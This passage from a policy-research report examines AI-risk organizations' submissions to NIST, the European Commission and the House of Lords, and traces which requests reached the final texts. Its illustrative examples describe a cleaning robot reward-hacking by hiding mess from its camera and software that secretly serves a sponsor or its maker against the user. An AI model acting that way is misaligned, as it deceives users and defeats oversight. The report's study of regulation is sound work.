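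GovAI's group could have accepted much of that argument, since it also wanted early research on measurement. CHAI's proposals would have fit it less well, because CHAI wanted companies to publish the side effects they expected and submit to user studies without waiting for a settled way to measure every harm. CHAI expected to learn what to measure partly from the results.

The Business Roundtable, the Center for Data Innovation, GovAI's group, CHAI and OpenAI all urged the United States to take an active part in setting international standards, but for different reasons. The Center for Data Innovation feared that China would shape the standards to disadvantage foreign firms, citing China's 2003 requirement that wireless devices use an encryption standard incompatible with those of other countries. OpenAI expected developers to deploy the same systems in many countries and wanted safety standards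 to apply across borders too. NIST could satisfy all five on this point without deciding whose reason was right, but not on safety in research, which GovAI's group had made a priority and the Business Roundtable left out of its recommendations.

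## What they asked the European Commission for

Unlike NIST, which could only publish voluntary standards, the European Commission could propose a law, and its 2020 White Paper set out options for one. GovAI, FLI and a group of Cambridge researchers sent the Commission detailed comments. Several of their requests described goal alignment, mostly as a conflict of interest between an AI system and the person using it, though none used the term.

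### The draft ethics guidelines, 2019

CSER commented on the draft ethics guidelines a year before the White Paper. Avin and Belfield, in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, answered the experts' request for more methods of making AI trustworthy. They took most of their suggestions from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report they had written with 24 other experts on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might use AI over the next five years. They listed four groups of methods:

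- **Learning from cybersecurity.** Developers could attack their own systems to find weaknesses, report vulnerabilities confidentially, build security features into AI chips, and use formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system will work as intended.
- **Openness models.** Developers could assess the risks of sensitive research before publishing it, share some results only with trusted parties, or sell the use of a system without revealing how it works.
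- **A culture of responsibility.** Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, and public accounts of AI would avoid both the "robot apocalypse" and the "automation boon".
- **Technological and policy solutions.** This group has no subheading of its own in the reply, but several methods seem to belong to it, such as protecting the privacy of training data and monitoring AI hardware, talent, code and data much as governments monitor fissile material.

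Avin and Belfield also wanted robustness and safety to remain separate requirements. They argued that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it could withstand an attack and was safe for the people crossing it.

Nearly all of these requests concern general safety or other issues, such as privacy. Formal verification comes closest to goal alignment, but it would prove only that a system meets its specification, which could still be wrong.

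The draft had invited comments on its disputed passage about long-term concerns. Avin and Belfield focused on people misusing AI in the near future and did not discuss the passage, even though CSER studies long-term risks.

CSER posted the reply on 26 February, more than three weeks after the deadline (CSER 2019). The authors had presumably sent it earlier. Cambridge researchers mentioned it as a past submission in later feedback, which CSER also posted. No other reply from the core roster is known.

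The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-society group, also commented on the draft. CDT (2019) wanted more emphasis on ways for people inside and outside a company to challenge its AI systems, and on assessing the laws, policies and human behaviour around a system as well as its software. CSER's proposals on whistleblowers and on attacking one's own systems would have helped people make such challenges.

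### What the White Paper proposed

The European Commission's White Paper, published on 19 February 2020, proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. A use would normally count as high-risk only if it was in a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and was itself likely to create significant risks. Software that books hospital appointments would meet only the first condition. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would count as high-risk in any sector.

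The requirements for high-risk systems covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Many of these systems would also need a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets legal requirements. Other AI systems would remain under existing law, and their makers could apply for a voluntary label.

The proposal on records already partly addressed goals, because developers might have to document "what the model shall optimise for". For the cleaning robot, they would write something like "no mess visible to the camera", and an alert inspector might notice the mistake. But under the proposed requirements, nobody had to check whether the objective was good.

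### Rare, widespread and connected harms

Both of the Commission's conditions depended on whether significant risks were likely. GovAI objected that catastrophes are usually unlikely. For example, an AI system in a nuclear power plant is unlikely to cause an accident, but if it did, the harm could be enormous. GovAI asked the Commission to define risk as a function of both likelihood and severity, which an existing EU method for assessing risk already did.

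The simplest such function multiplies the two. Suppose one system has a 50 per cent chance each year of causing €1 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €100 billion. Their expected damage per year is:

0.5 × €1 million = €0.5 million

0.0001 × €100 billion = €10 million

The second system is 20 times worse on this measure, although it will probably never cause damage. A test based only on whether harm was likely would identify the first system but miss the second. The comparison depends heavily on the small probability, however. If the true chance is one in a million, the second system's expected damage falls to €100,000, less than the first system's. GovAI accepted that such probabilities are difficult to estimate but thought that regulators could do so reasonably.

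Belfield and colleagues at Cambridge saw less of a problem. They thought the Commission's approach already took account of both severity and likelihood, and they gave nuclear plant operations as an example of a high-risk use. The two friendly groups disagreed about whether the definition needed fixing.

GovAI was also concerned about AI that works in several sectors, such as a personal assistant or a cybersecurity tool. The Commission had not explained how to assess these systems, which might escape scrutiny even though they could pose more risk than single-sector systems. GovAI expected them to become more common, and cited OpenAI's language model GPT-3, then a few weeks old, as a sign that AI was becoming more general.

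GovAI also wanted the Commission to consider how many people use a system and how often, so that a system dealing with millions of Europeans every day would face more scrutiny than an otherwise similar one dealing with a few hundred once a week. This could also reduce the burden on small companies. GovAI added that an algorithm recommending posts on social media might damage public debate without clearly harming any particular person. It advised the Commission to be careful on this point, because media reports that YouTube steered viewers towards increasingly radical videos had not held up on closer inspection.

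Some harms come from several systems interacting. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of US share value disappeared. The market soon recovered, partly because of automatic trading halts that regulators had introduced after the crash of 1987. In defence or cybersecurity, a similar failure might be irreversible. GovAI therefore asked for extra robustness requirements for closely connected systems, and for tests that reproduced those connections. Belfield and colleagues made the same request, also citing flash crashes.

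GovAI proposed a shared database of AI incidents, cases of unexpected or undesired behaviour that caused or could have caused harm. Companies might hesitate to report incidents that damaged their reputations, so GovAI suggested anonymous reporting, legal requirements to report, and payments for reports. The European Medicines Agency already kept a central store of drug safety reports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency kept one for incidents at nuclear plants.

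GovAI also asked for more research into testing. It was less optimistic than CSER had been about formal verification, writing that developers could not yet apply it to machine learning. It mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote, in the title of a paper by Bostrom and two colleagues that it cited in support of flexible rules.

### Systems that keep learning after sale

A product can change after it passes a conformity assessment. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of an office cleaning robot that keeps learning from each customer, such as how long to leave a half-full coffee cup before clearing it away. The robots leave the factory with the same training but gradually diverge, and their maker may not be able to see how. A voice assistant that learns through one central model is easier for its maker to monitor.

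FLI wanted producers to resubmit such systems for assessment at intervals set by officials. The interval would depend on how much new data the system was learning from, how much its surroundings differed from its training environment, and whether anyone was likely to manipulate it. The cleaning robots would have no single model to retest, so inspectors might audit a random sample, or customers might take over legal responsibility for keeping their robots safe. FLI admitted that these ideas needed more research and that such systems were still fairly uncommon.

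FLI also asked the Commission to limit two legal defences. These let a producer avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not reveal the defect, or if the defect arose only after the sale. FLI argued that neither defence should cover harm from a system's own learning, because it was already well known that such systems could develop in unforeseen ways. It also wanted producers to have to monitor their products in use, as German law already required.

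These requests are for general safety, but reassessment could still reveal that a system's goals have changed. For example, a robot might learn to hide mess only after an office manager starts rewarding it for speed.

### Tiers of risk and goals pursued too well

FLI thought dividing AI into high-risk and everything else would give companies a strong incentive to argue that their products were not high-risk. It preferred several tiers and pointed to a five-level scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The lowest level had no special rules. Higher levels added a published risk assessment, then approval before use, then continuous oversight, and the top level imposed a complete or partial ban. Belfield and colleagues also recommended tiers and cited the same German scheme.

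FLI raised loss of control when discussing the top tier. It wrote that, as AI advanced, a lack of human control and of "predictable AI alignment with goals" might make bans necessary. This is the clearest reference to goal alignment in the three submissions, but FLI used it to argue for more tiers and did not ask the Commission to require alignment or test for it.

FLI came closer to such a request in its discussion of harm to society. It asked the Commission to monitor for harm from AI systems that achieve their goals "too well". MIRI's Nate Soares had used almost the same phrase in 2016. FLI's example was a system that maximizes clicks, and CHAI had used the same example in its comments to NIST. The request describes goal alignment in different words, but a busy official could easily miss it. The relevant recommendation, one of ten in FLI's summary, mentioned only "societal harms".

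FLI quoted the US budget office's draft memorandum to show that another government recognized the problem. The memorandum warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". FLI noted that it had commented on that draft with partner organizations. If CSER's 2019 reply arrived on time, these two responses raise the core roster's confirmed responses to the ten consultations from 11 to 13, and its lowest possible response rate from 14 to 16 per cent.

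### Loyalty and conflicts of interest

A 2020 paper by Anthony Aguirre of FLI and three colleagues calls an AI system loyal if its designers have minimized conflicts of interest, made any remaining ones visible, and put users' interests first. FLI quoted the paper and GovAI cited it.

FLI reused an example from its joint letter to NIST, in which a mapping service lets commercial interests influence its routes. The service has not malfunctioned, and its owner may be satisfied with it, but drivers think they are getting the fastest route. GovAI gave the example of a virtual assistant that recommends its maker's products when better ones are available, and noted that users would struggle to identify "such misalignment" because the company knows far more than they do.

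Both organizations wanted companies to disclose these conflicts. GovAI suggested that companies disclose how a product makes money and label sponsored results. This counts as a request for goal alignment, though not in those words, because a company would have to reveal that its system pursues something besides the user's interests. It is a weak form, since the company could add a label without changing the system. A stricter reader could reasonably class the request as transparency and exclude it from the goal alignment requests.

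FLI went further and asked for loyalty to be part of the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. Regulators would watch for systems whose designers have secretly given them a different goal from the one users believe they are pursuing. For example, an educational program might seem to choose the most useful articles for a student while trying, on a sponsor's behalf, to change the student's mind about nicotine products or taxes. This is a much stronger request for goal alignment, because a label might not be enough for such a program to pass the assessment.

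The cleaning robot hides the mess because its designer made a mistake, whereas the designer of the educational program wants it to mislead the student. OpenAI had told NIST that AI should act on the values of its developers or operators, which the educational program would do. A loyal system would put its user first, but this offers less protection to everyone else, since the system could help its user spread disinformation.

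The Commission's narrow definition of high-risk would also have limited the effect of FLI's request. Education was not among the White Paper's example sectors, so the program might never have been assessed. FLI did ask for a broad list of sectors, which would have made an assessment more likely.

FLI also wanted professional duties to still apply when AI does a professional's work. If a financial adviser must act in a client's interests, a company that replaces the adviser with software should have the same duty. This is partly a request for goal alignment, because software that steered clients towards expensive products could breach the company's duty. Other duties, such as keeping medical information private, have little to do with goals.

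Belfield and colleagues made the same request, and both submissions say that the duties "should be reciprocated by the responsible agent making use of the AI system". The authors must have shared a draft or worked from the same text, so their agreement on this point should not count as two independent opinions.

### The Cambridge researchers' defence of the framework

Belfield and colleagues spent much of their submission defending what the Commission had already written. Their main recommendation was to keep the framework and "not water it down", and many of their other recommendations begin with the word "keep". This was sensible because companies were likely to attack the proposal, and the submission gave officials support to cite for each clause.

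Belfield and colleagues argued that a self-driving car should face requirements at least as strict as those for building the bridge it crosses. They wanted independent testing centres to assess high-risk systems before sale, because developers are often not experts in the risks their systems could cause. They named Volkswagen and Boeing among the companies where self-assessment had failed. They also opposed exempting systems already in use.

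Some of their requests were new, including one that developers record how much computing power they used to build and test a system. An auditor who found that a company had far more computing power than it had reported using could then ask what the rest was for. The researchers considered computing power as important to AI progress as data and better algorithms.

They also wanted developers to record incidents, including "reward hacking", as when the cleaning robot earns its reward by hiding the mess. This is partly a request for goal alignment in different words, although it also covers ordinary bugs. Other developers could learn from these records if they went into a shared database.

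Belfield and colleagues also wanted the requirements to apply to suppliers of general AI components, as well as to the companies that build products with them. If a company built a medical product around such a component, for example, the fault might be in the component. They wanted suppliers covered because the component itself might need testing and its buyer might not be able to provide everything the testers needed. They expected components to become more general and developers to combine them into larger systems. GovAI had noticed the same trend but had concentrated on finished products that work in several sectors.

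The researchers were sceptical of nominal human oversight. People tend to trust a system that is usually right, and may be unprepared when it fails. An operator with little real control could also be blamed for the failure. They suggested having people check a random sample of the system's outputs, and automatically stopping the system when its inputs or outputs fell outside a safe range.

The researchers mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI only briefly in the submission. They included "advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control" in a long list of concerns, after failures in traffic safety and energy grids, and did not elaborate.

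### The letter on foresight

On 14 June 2020, the last day of the consultation, the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* asked the Commission to regulate AI with its likely future forms in mind. The letter compared AI to the internet, whose development had depended on policy choices. Laws can outlast the conditions they were written for, and the signatories expected AI to become more capable, more general and more likely to keep learning. They hoped the Commission would resist pressure to weaken regulation or downplay the risks.

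More than 120 people signed the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *June 2020 Newsletter* (2020). They included Stuart Russell and others from CHAI, and people from FHI, CSER and CFI. Most signatories were university researchers with no listed connection to an AI-risk organization, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter's questions were about recommendations that are difficult to predict, huge online systems that include people, and software agents that replace or impersonate people. It did not mention goal alignment or catastrophe. This choice of topics probably made it easier for a wide range of researchers to sign, but the letter gave officials no specific wording to adopt.

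The table sorts the main requests from the three White Paper submissions and the letter. "In part" means a request also covers matters unrelated to an AI system's goals.

| From | Request | Class |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Define risk by likelihood and severity | General safety |
| GovAI | Clarify how to assess systems that work in several sectors | General safety |
| GovAI | Consider the scale of use | General safety |
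| GovAI | Test closely connected systems together | General safety |
| GovAI | Keep a database of incidents | General safety |
| GovAI and FLI | Disclose conflicts of interest | Goal alignment in other words |
| FLI | Reassess and monitor systems that keep learning | General safety |
| FLI | Limit producers' defences against liability | General safety |
| FLI | Monitor for harm from goals achieved "too well" | Goal alignment in other words |
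| FLI | Include loyalty in conformity assessments | Goal alignment in other words |
| FLI and Cambridge researchers | Use several tiers of risk | General safety |
| FLI and Cambridge researchers | Carry professional duties over to AI | Goal alignment in other words, in part |
| Cambridge researchers | Keep independent assessment before sale | General safety |
| Cambridge researchers | Record computing power | Something else |
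| Cambridge researchers | Record incidents, including reward hacking | Goal alignment in other words, in part |
| Cambridge researchers | Cover suppliers of multi-purpose components | General safety |
| Open letter | Allow for future forms of AI | Something else |

### What companies and other groups wanted

Google filed its response in late May, according to Business Insider India's *Google responds to European Commission's call for responsible AI* (2020). In *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, Google supported a risk-based approach but asked for a "more carefully nuanced" definition of high-risk AI. FLI and CDT also wanted more nuance, CDT in its *Supporting Document for EU Commission Open Consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020). But FLI wanted extra tiers so that medium-risk systems would face some rules, while Google stressed that requirements should not unduly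 limit innovation.

DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for digital technology, wanted new rules to target specific uses and wanted officials to distinguish between business and consumer products. GovAI and the Cambridge researchers also supported the Commission's two conditions, so industry, CDT and the AI-risk organizations all supported the basic idea of regulating according to risk.

Two other respondents opposed limiting regulation to high-risk uses. Open Society Foundations' *Response to European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called for a broader law, public registers of automated systems in government, and bans on some uses in areas such as policing and immigration. The other response came from the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. In *Submission to the European Commission on "White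 Paper on AI"*, Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020) argued that a system's effects, rather than its sector, should determine whether the law applied. They warned that even a spreadsheet can do harm when officials use it to automate decisions.

AI Now also questioned whether the Commission should be promoting AI at all. It wanted public impact assessments that could end in a decision not to build or use a system. The AI-risk organizations mostly focused on how to make AI safe enough to sell, though FLI supported a tier for bans. Belfield and colleagues agreed with AI Now on facial recognition and asked for a moratorium on remote biometric identification in public places. DIGITALEUROPE thought existing law already provided many safeguards and encouraged a public debate.

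Industry and the AI-risk organizations differed most clearly over who should check high-risk systems. Google wanted existing regulators to include AI in their reviews. Where no rules applied, it wanted companies to assess themselves using official guidance, possibly with further scrutiny after launch. DIGITALEUROPE thought assessment before sale would often be impractical and preferred companies' internal processes and industry standards. GovAI and the Cambridge researchers insisted on independent assessment. Both sides said they were protecting small companies. Google expected self-assessment to encourage small companies to launch new services, while GovAI thought it would burden them with work an independent centre could do.

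DIGITALEUROPE also saw few gaps in the law on safety and liability, while FLI had found several. Their positions partly overlapped, since DIGITALEUROPE accepted that strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage even if it was not at fault, might suit some high-risk cases.

Respondents split differently over the voluntary label. Belfield and colleagues strongly supported it. DIGITALEUROPE called it premature. Google said, in a passage FLI quoted, that it would "rather not" have one because small firms would struggle with the cost. FLI supported a label as one tool among several but doubted that enough companies would take part or that consumers would understand it.

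AI Now criticized AI safety research as "too narrowly focused on technological fixes". It wanted the Commission to learn from aerospace and nuclear engineering, where safety work covers the people, organizations and infrastructure around a machine. It argued that AI failures rarely come from technical features alone, and more often come from a weak safety culture, poor specifications or the way people and machines interact.

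Part of that diagnosis is close to the problem of goal alignment. Kak and colleagues warned that developers often optimize AI for a narrow set of measures, such as predictive accuracy, and that using it at scale without access to the code could be disastrous. Their example was Facebook's advertising system, which researchers had found to discriminate by race and gender. They asked for outside auditors to have access to such systems. CHAI, which had a similar worry about narrow objectives, had instead asked NIST for outside audits of how AI products affect their users.

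## Checking the requests against the final texts

When a request turns up in a final text, it may have come from the comment that made it, from another commenter, or from officials who had the same idea. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Was the wording already in the draft? If so, comments on the draft cannot have put it there, although comments from an earlier round might have.
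2. Is it in the final text? Officials may copy a request word for word, weaken it, or take up the subject in their own words.
3. Did others ask for the same thing? Each additional commenter makes it harder to credit any one of them.
4. Does the agency credit anyone? A quotation with a name attached shows that officials read the response, but silence shows very little.

A long match is better evidence than a short one. Suppose officials act on one comment in five, and use the proposed wording nine times in ten when they do. If a comment proposes a single common word, that word might appear in the final text 30 per cent of the time anyway. When it does appear, the chance that officials acted on the comment is:

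(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

A whole sentence might appear anyway only 1 per cent of the time, which gives:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.96

These numbers are invented, and the second answer falls quickly if several organizations sent in the same sentence.

### NIST's plan

NIST released its draft of *U.S. Leadership in AI* on 2 July 2019 and submitted the final plan, under the same title, on 9 August, three weeks after comments closed. The table shows what happened to the ten changes proposed by the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

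| Proposed change | Final plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match standards to each category in NIST's tables | Footnotes give examples for a few more categories | Not adopted |
| Delete the sentence leaving risk decisions to system owners | Sentence kept, with limits | Partly adopted |
| State that ethical, governance and privacy standards are under way | No such sentence | Not adopted |
| Stop tying ethical considerations to the degree of risk | Tie kept and made more detailed | Not adopted |
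| Add safety throughout the life cycle | Same sentence | Adopted |
| Add fairness and accountability | Accountability only | Partly adopted |
| Add security to the purposes of testing | Same word | Adopted |
| Extend auditing to the broader consequences of use | New wording on predicted and actual outcomes | Partly adopted |
| Refer to "safe and trustworthy" products in procurement | No such words | Not adopted |
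| Ask for a "principled, but flexible" approach | "Flexible" only | Not adopted |

The clearest success was the sentence on life cycles. The draft listed two points of consensus about ethics in standards. The final plan listed three, and the third is the GovAI group's sentence, unchanged, on the need for systems that work in a "robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". The match is long enough that the July comment is probably the source of the wording. But the OECD principles already contained the idea, and the group noted that several other responses to NIST had used similar language. The comment therefore probably affected NIST's wording more than its decision to include the point.

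NIST rewrote the sentence about system owners instead of deleting it. The August version let owners and users decide "within existing regulations and policies", which answers the group's point about existing rules. On the group's other complaint, that the risks may fall on other people, NIST only added a mention of risks to "individuals, communities, and society at large" just before this sentence, and did not give those people a say in the decision.

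The evidence for the one-word changes is weaker. Any of the other 42 commenters could have suggested "accountability", and the parts of the Department of Homeland Security that commented had their own reasons to want security testing. NIST also changed its list of trustworthy characteristics in ways the group had not asked for. It dropped privacy, replaced robustness with resiliency, and added objectivity, possibly in response to the request for fairness. Accountability appears in only one of the plan's lists and not in the executive summary, which busy readers are most likely to see.

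The new passage on auditing, the most relevant to goal alignment, says that auditing tools can help people document "gaps between predicted and achieved" outcomes. For example, an auditor could find a mess that a cleaning robot had hidden under a rug, but only by looking under the rug instead of relying on the robot's camera. NIST also added that descriptions of how people use AI should cover the practical implications for those affected. Neither passage uses the group's wording, so it is hard to know whether the comment led to them.

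NIST moved away from the group's position on ethics. The final plan tied ethical considerations to the type, likelihood, degree and consequence of the risk, while the draft had mentioned only the degree.

### The June requests to NIST

The letters of June 2019 arrived before the draft, so they could have influenced both the draft and the final plan. Both recommend testbeds, but describe them by quoting a 2015 study of cybersecurity experiments. Neither includes the National Testbed that GovAI's group wanted within NIST or the AI Safety Testbed that OpenAI proposed. In the final plan, NIST added only that testbeds should help "to advance standards development". NIST was already familiar with robotics competitions and other testing programmes, and there is little reason to credit either organization with the recommendation.

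Neither version mentions declarations of side effects or the published accounts of potential harm that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) wanted from companies. Assistance games are also absent, but CHAI had not proposed them as a standard.

CHAI had argued that optimizing a fixed objective was already a de facto standard. In a footnote added to the final plan, NIST wrote that some aspects of AI do not lend themselves to standards, and gave the field's mathematical foundations, including optimization, as an example. The footnote does not show that NIST was responding to CHAI.

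Another new footnote comes closer to goal alignment than anything else in the plan. It advises organizations to work out which values a product should reflect, consider how those values vary between groups of people, and then build systems that incorporate them. None of the ten changes requested in July included this. The advice assumes that people can state their values before they build the system, which CHAI had told NIST they cannot fully do.

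NIST credited commenters mostly as a group. Its announcement mentioned comments from more than 40 organizations in industry, academia and government. The plan quotes two respondents by name, the Center for Data Innovation and IEEE (an engineering society that writes standards). Both quotations were already in the July draft. An appendix lists OpenAI as the source of a software toolkit but does not mention its proposals.

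The Center for Data Innovation could also reach officials through NIST's workshop on 30 May, where it presented the panel discussion with speakers from Microsoft, Nvidia and the White House. More than 400 people took part in the workshop in person or online. Even a quotation in the final text therefore does not prove that a written comment persuaded officials.

### The EU's ethics guidelines

The EU expert group kept a passage on longer-term concerns in its final guidelines of April 2019 but removed most of its content, including the warning that self-improving AI might lose its alignment with human values. The final text says that some long-term concerns are conceivable and that their possible impact calls for regular assessment. A footnote adds that some people count artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among these concerns, while many others think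 them unrealistic.

Metzinger was therefore nearly right to complain that the substance had been destroyed, although the subject remained in the final text. Comparing the versions cannot explain the cut, because it doesn't show how many of the comments the European Commission received on the draft supported each side.

CSER seems to have missed an opportunity by choosing not to discuss the passage in its reply, because defending existing wording is usually easier than adding new wording. But even Häggström, who had closer access to the drafting, had no success, so a letter from CSER might well have made no difference.

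### The White Paper and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ten months after the White Paper consultation closed. Parliament and the member states then negotiated changes, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

| Request in 2020 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Several tiers of risk | Bans, rules for high-risk systems, transparency duties for some others, voluntary codes for the rest | The same tiers, with separate rules for general-purpose models |
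| Attention to AI that works across sectors | No separate rules | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, and more where a model poses systemic risk |
| Monitoring after sale | Required for high-risk systems | Required for high-risk systems |
| Reporting of incidents | Serious incidents, including some that might have caused harm | Serious incidents that led to harm |
| Records of computing power | Part of the documentation for high-risk systems | Kept, and extended to general-purpose models |
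| Loyalty to the user as part of assessment | No such test | No such test |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Cambridge researchers got the tiers they wanted, but they share the credit with many others. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels in 2019, and FLI noted that the White Paper referred to that scheme. EU law on medical devices already had four risk classes, with 22 criteria for choosing between them. The European Commission did not need the comments to learn that tiers were possible, though it may have learned from them that tiers had support.

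The White Paper had also covered part of FLI's request on systems that keep learning, saying that they might need repeated assessments over their lifetime. FLI mainly added that officials should set the interval. The Act instead requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, and changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. An office cleaning robot could therefore go on learning for years within those limits without another assessment.

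Monitoring after sale had precedents in German product law and EU drug safety, and FLI cited both in its comments. Under the Act, incident reports go to the authorities, whereas GovAI had wanted a shared database that also covered near misses. The Cambridge researchers wanted developers to record reward hacking, but reports under the Act would seldom include it, because behavior such as a robot hiding a mess instead of cleaning it up rarely causes a serious incident.

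In the EU case, the best candidate for influence is the Cambridge researchers' request for records of computing power. The White Paper had not listed these records, but the 2021 proposal required documentation of the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate a high-risk system. The request was unusual and narrow, and the new duty appeared in the next official text. Ruling out another source would require searching the other 1,200 or so contributions, and officials could also have thought of the requirement themselves.

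The 2020 comments are less likely to have influenced the rules on general-purpose models, though those rules are a more important change. GovAI and the Cambridge researchers had both warned in 2020 that AI was becoming more general. The Commission then left general-purpose models out of its proposal, and negotiators added the rules later, while ChatGPT was making the technology famous. The comments were good forecasts, but later lobbying and events were much more likely to have affected the outcome.

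FLI's request on loyalty largely failed. The Act bans some manipulative systems, which might include the deceptive educational program in FLI's example if it did serious enough harm. Assessors do not have to check whether a system puts its user's interests first. Developers of high-risk systems do have to document what a system is designed to optimize for, but the White Paper already included that idea before it received any comments.

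### The House of Lords report

The Lords committee published no draft, so the comparison starts with its final report of April 2018. In the report's summary, as quoted by The Entrepreneurs Network, the committee acknowledged that it had discussed superintelligent machines but judged the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". FHI and CSER had therefore got the committee to consider long-term risk, or at least had not been alone in raising it, but the committee set it aside.

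The committee's conclusion was closer to the view of Privacy International, which had worried that attention to speculative technologies would distract from systems already in use. Crediting rights groups with influence requires the same caution as crediting AI-risk organizations. Many witnesses worked on present-day problems, so the similarity does not show that Privacy International persuaded the committee.

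The Entrepreneurs Network thought the Lords were being short-sighted. It cited a survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. It urged the committee to take up FHI's offer of help with policy.

### Official statements on goal alignment

Goal alignment also appeared in official texts independently of the comments of 2017–2020. The US government's October 2016 research plan described "human-AI ethics and value alignment" as an open research area. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022) quotes that sentence and agrees, but asks to whom AI systems should be aligned, because a system that serves one person needs a different design from one that serves society as a whole.

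Earlier comments may still have contributed to that sentence. MIRI, FHI, FLI and OpenAI had asked the White House to support alignment research three months before the plan came out. So had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which represented far more researchers and was less likely to seem alarmist.

The effect of comments is easier to judge for the US budget office's draft memorandum of January 2020. FLI and its partners commented on a draft that already contained a sentence warning that an AI system's goals might diverge from human intent. Their comment therefore cannot have produced that sentence, though it could have helped keep it in the final text.

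The sentence probably remained in the final memorandum, M-21-06, of November 2020. The Future of Life Institute cited page 12 of the draft for the warning in its 2020 comments to the European Commission. In later comments to NIST, it cited page 13 of the final memorandum while asking for ways to prevent "outsized risks". The similar page numbers suggest that the passage was kept, but they don't show whether the budget office softened the wording.

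The AI Act has a similar passage in one of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without imposing duties. It lists unintended problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent" among the risks to consider in general-purpose models, and attributes this to international approaches to AI risk. In their known White Paper submissions, none of the core-roster organizations had asked for such a statement, which appeared four years later.

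### What studies of influence can show

Lake compared consultation responses with the AI Act on a much larger scale. Respondents had attached 440 position papers to the White Paper consultation, and Lake kept 326 after removing those in other languages or with too little content. Lake then used a set of written rules to find sentences that expressed a policy belief, such as support for human oversight or concern about regulatory burden. About 9 per cent of sentences did. Lake sorted the papers into six groups by emphasis and applied the same rules to the White Paper and the Act.

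The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two texts divide their attention between themes in the same proportions. Suppose a law has four sentences on oversight for every one on innovation. A paper with three on oversight and one on innovation scores:

(4 × 3 + 1 × 1) ÷ (√17 × √10) = 0.997

A paper with the opposite emphasis, one on oversight and three on innovation, scores:

(4 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ (√17 × √10) = 0.54

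The first paper would score 0.997 whether or not anyone in Brussels had read it. A paper could also score well while disagreeing with the law, because the score measures how much a text discusses oversight and may not show whether its writer wants more or less of it. Lake's rules reduce this problem by counting complaints about burdens as a separate theme.

Lake found that ideas about regulatory design, oversight and administrative responsibility were more visible in the Act than broad ethical or strategic claims. The proposed explanation is that a law needs duties that officials can enforce, so requests already written as duties are more likely to reach the final text, whoever makes them. The AI-risk organizations' requests fit this explanation. It is much easier to write a legal duty to monitor products or record computing power than an enforceable rule against a system that achieves its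 goals "too well".

However, the same pattern could have appeared without any consultation. Laws consist largely of duties and procedures, while white papers set out aims, so the emphasis would shift anyway. Lake treats the matches as correspondence and does not claim they show influence. The thesis also names other possible causes, including the Commission's own discretion and the negotiations in Parliament.

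Better evidence would come from inside the agencies. Officials who sort comments often keep spreadsheets of each suggestion and what they decided to do about it, and researchers can request these under freedom-of-information laws. NIST's comment form, which required a line number, a reason and replacement text for every change, would have made such a record easy to keep. Interviews with drafters could also help, though they may not remember years later which of several similar letters they had read. A single entry in NIST's files could show whether the agency took the sentence on life cycles from GovAI's group.

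## Testing explanations for who responded and who did not

FHI answered all three consultations with searchable lists, while MIRI and GCRI answered none of them. AI-risk organizations rarely asked for goal alignment by name in their submissions. Five explanations seem plausible, and more than one may be true, but their predictions differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Few policy staff and little money | The same names recur, and organizations respond more after hiring |
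| A choice to do research or give private advice | Some organizations stay silent although they could afford to respond |
| Caution about early regulation or seeming alarmist | Organizations respond, but request mild measures and avoid talk of catastrophe |
| Questions that left no room for goal alignment | The same organizations raise it when an agency asks about risk |
| Weak outreach by agencies | Organizations miss consultations they would have answered |

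### Policy staff and money

A few people did much of the work. GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, reported in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that it had five full-time researchers that year. By the time of his *GovAI Annual Report 2019* it had seven, and one person, Peter Cihon, had led the joint letter to NIST. Markus Anderljung gave his title in *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report* as Head of Operations & Policy Engagement, so he was in charge of dealing with governments and also helped run the office.

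At Cambridge, Haydn Belfield worked on CSER's reply about the EU ethics guidelines, the July comment to NIST and the White Paper response. Jessica Cussins was working on policy at FLI by late 2018, when the Future of Life Institute's *FLI December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced her online guide to AI policy. Stanford HAI's profile *Jessica Cussins Newman* lists her at FLI, CLTC and The Future Society at the same time. FLI and CLTC both signed the letters to NIST, and one person could have represented both.

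Money explains less about who responded. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020, according to Longterm Wiki. Yet it appears on neither NIST list, while FLI, which CSER described as volunteer-run, appears on both. The difference seems to be whether someone's job included policy.

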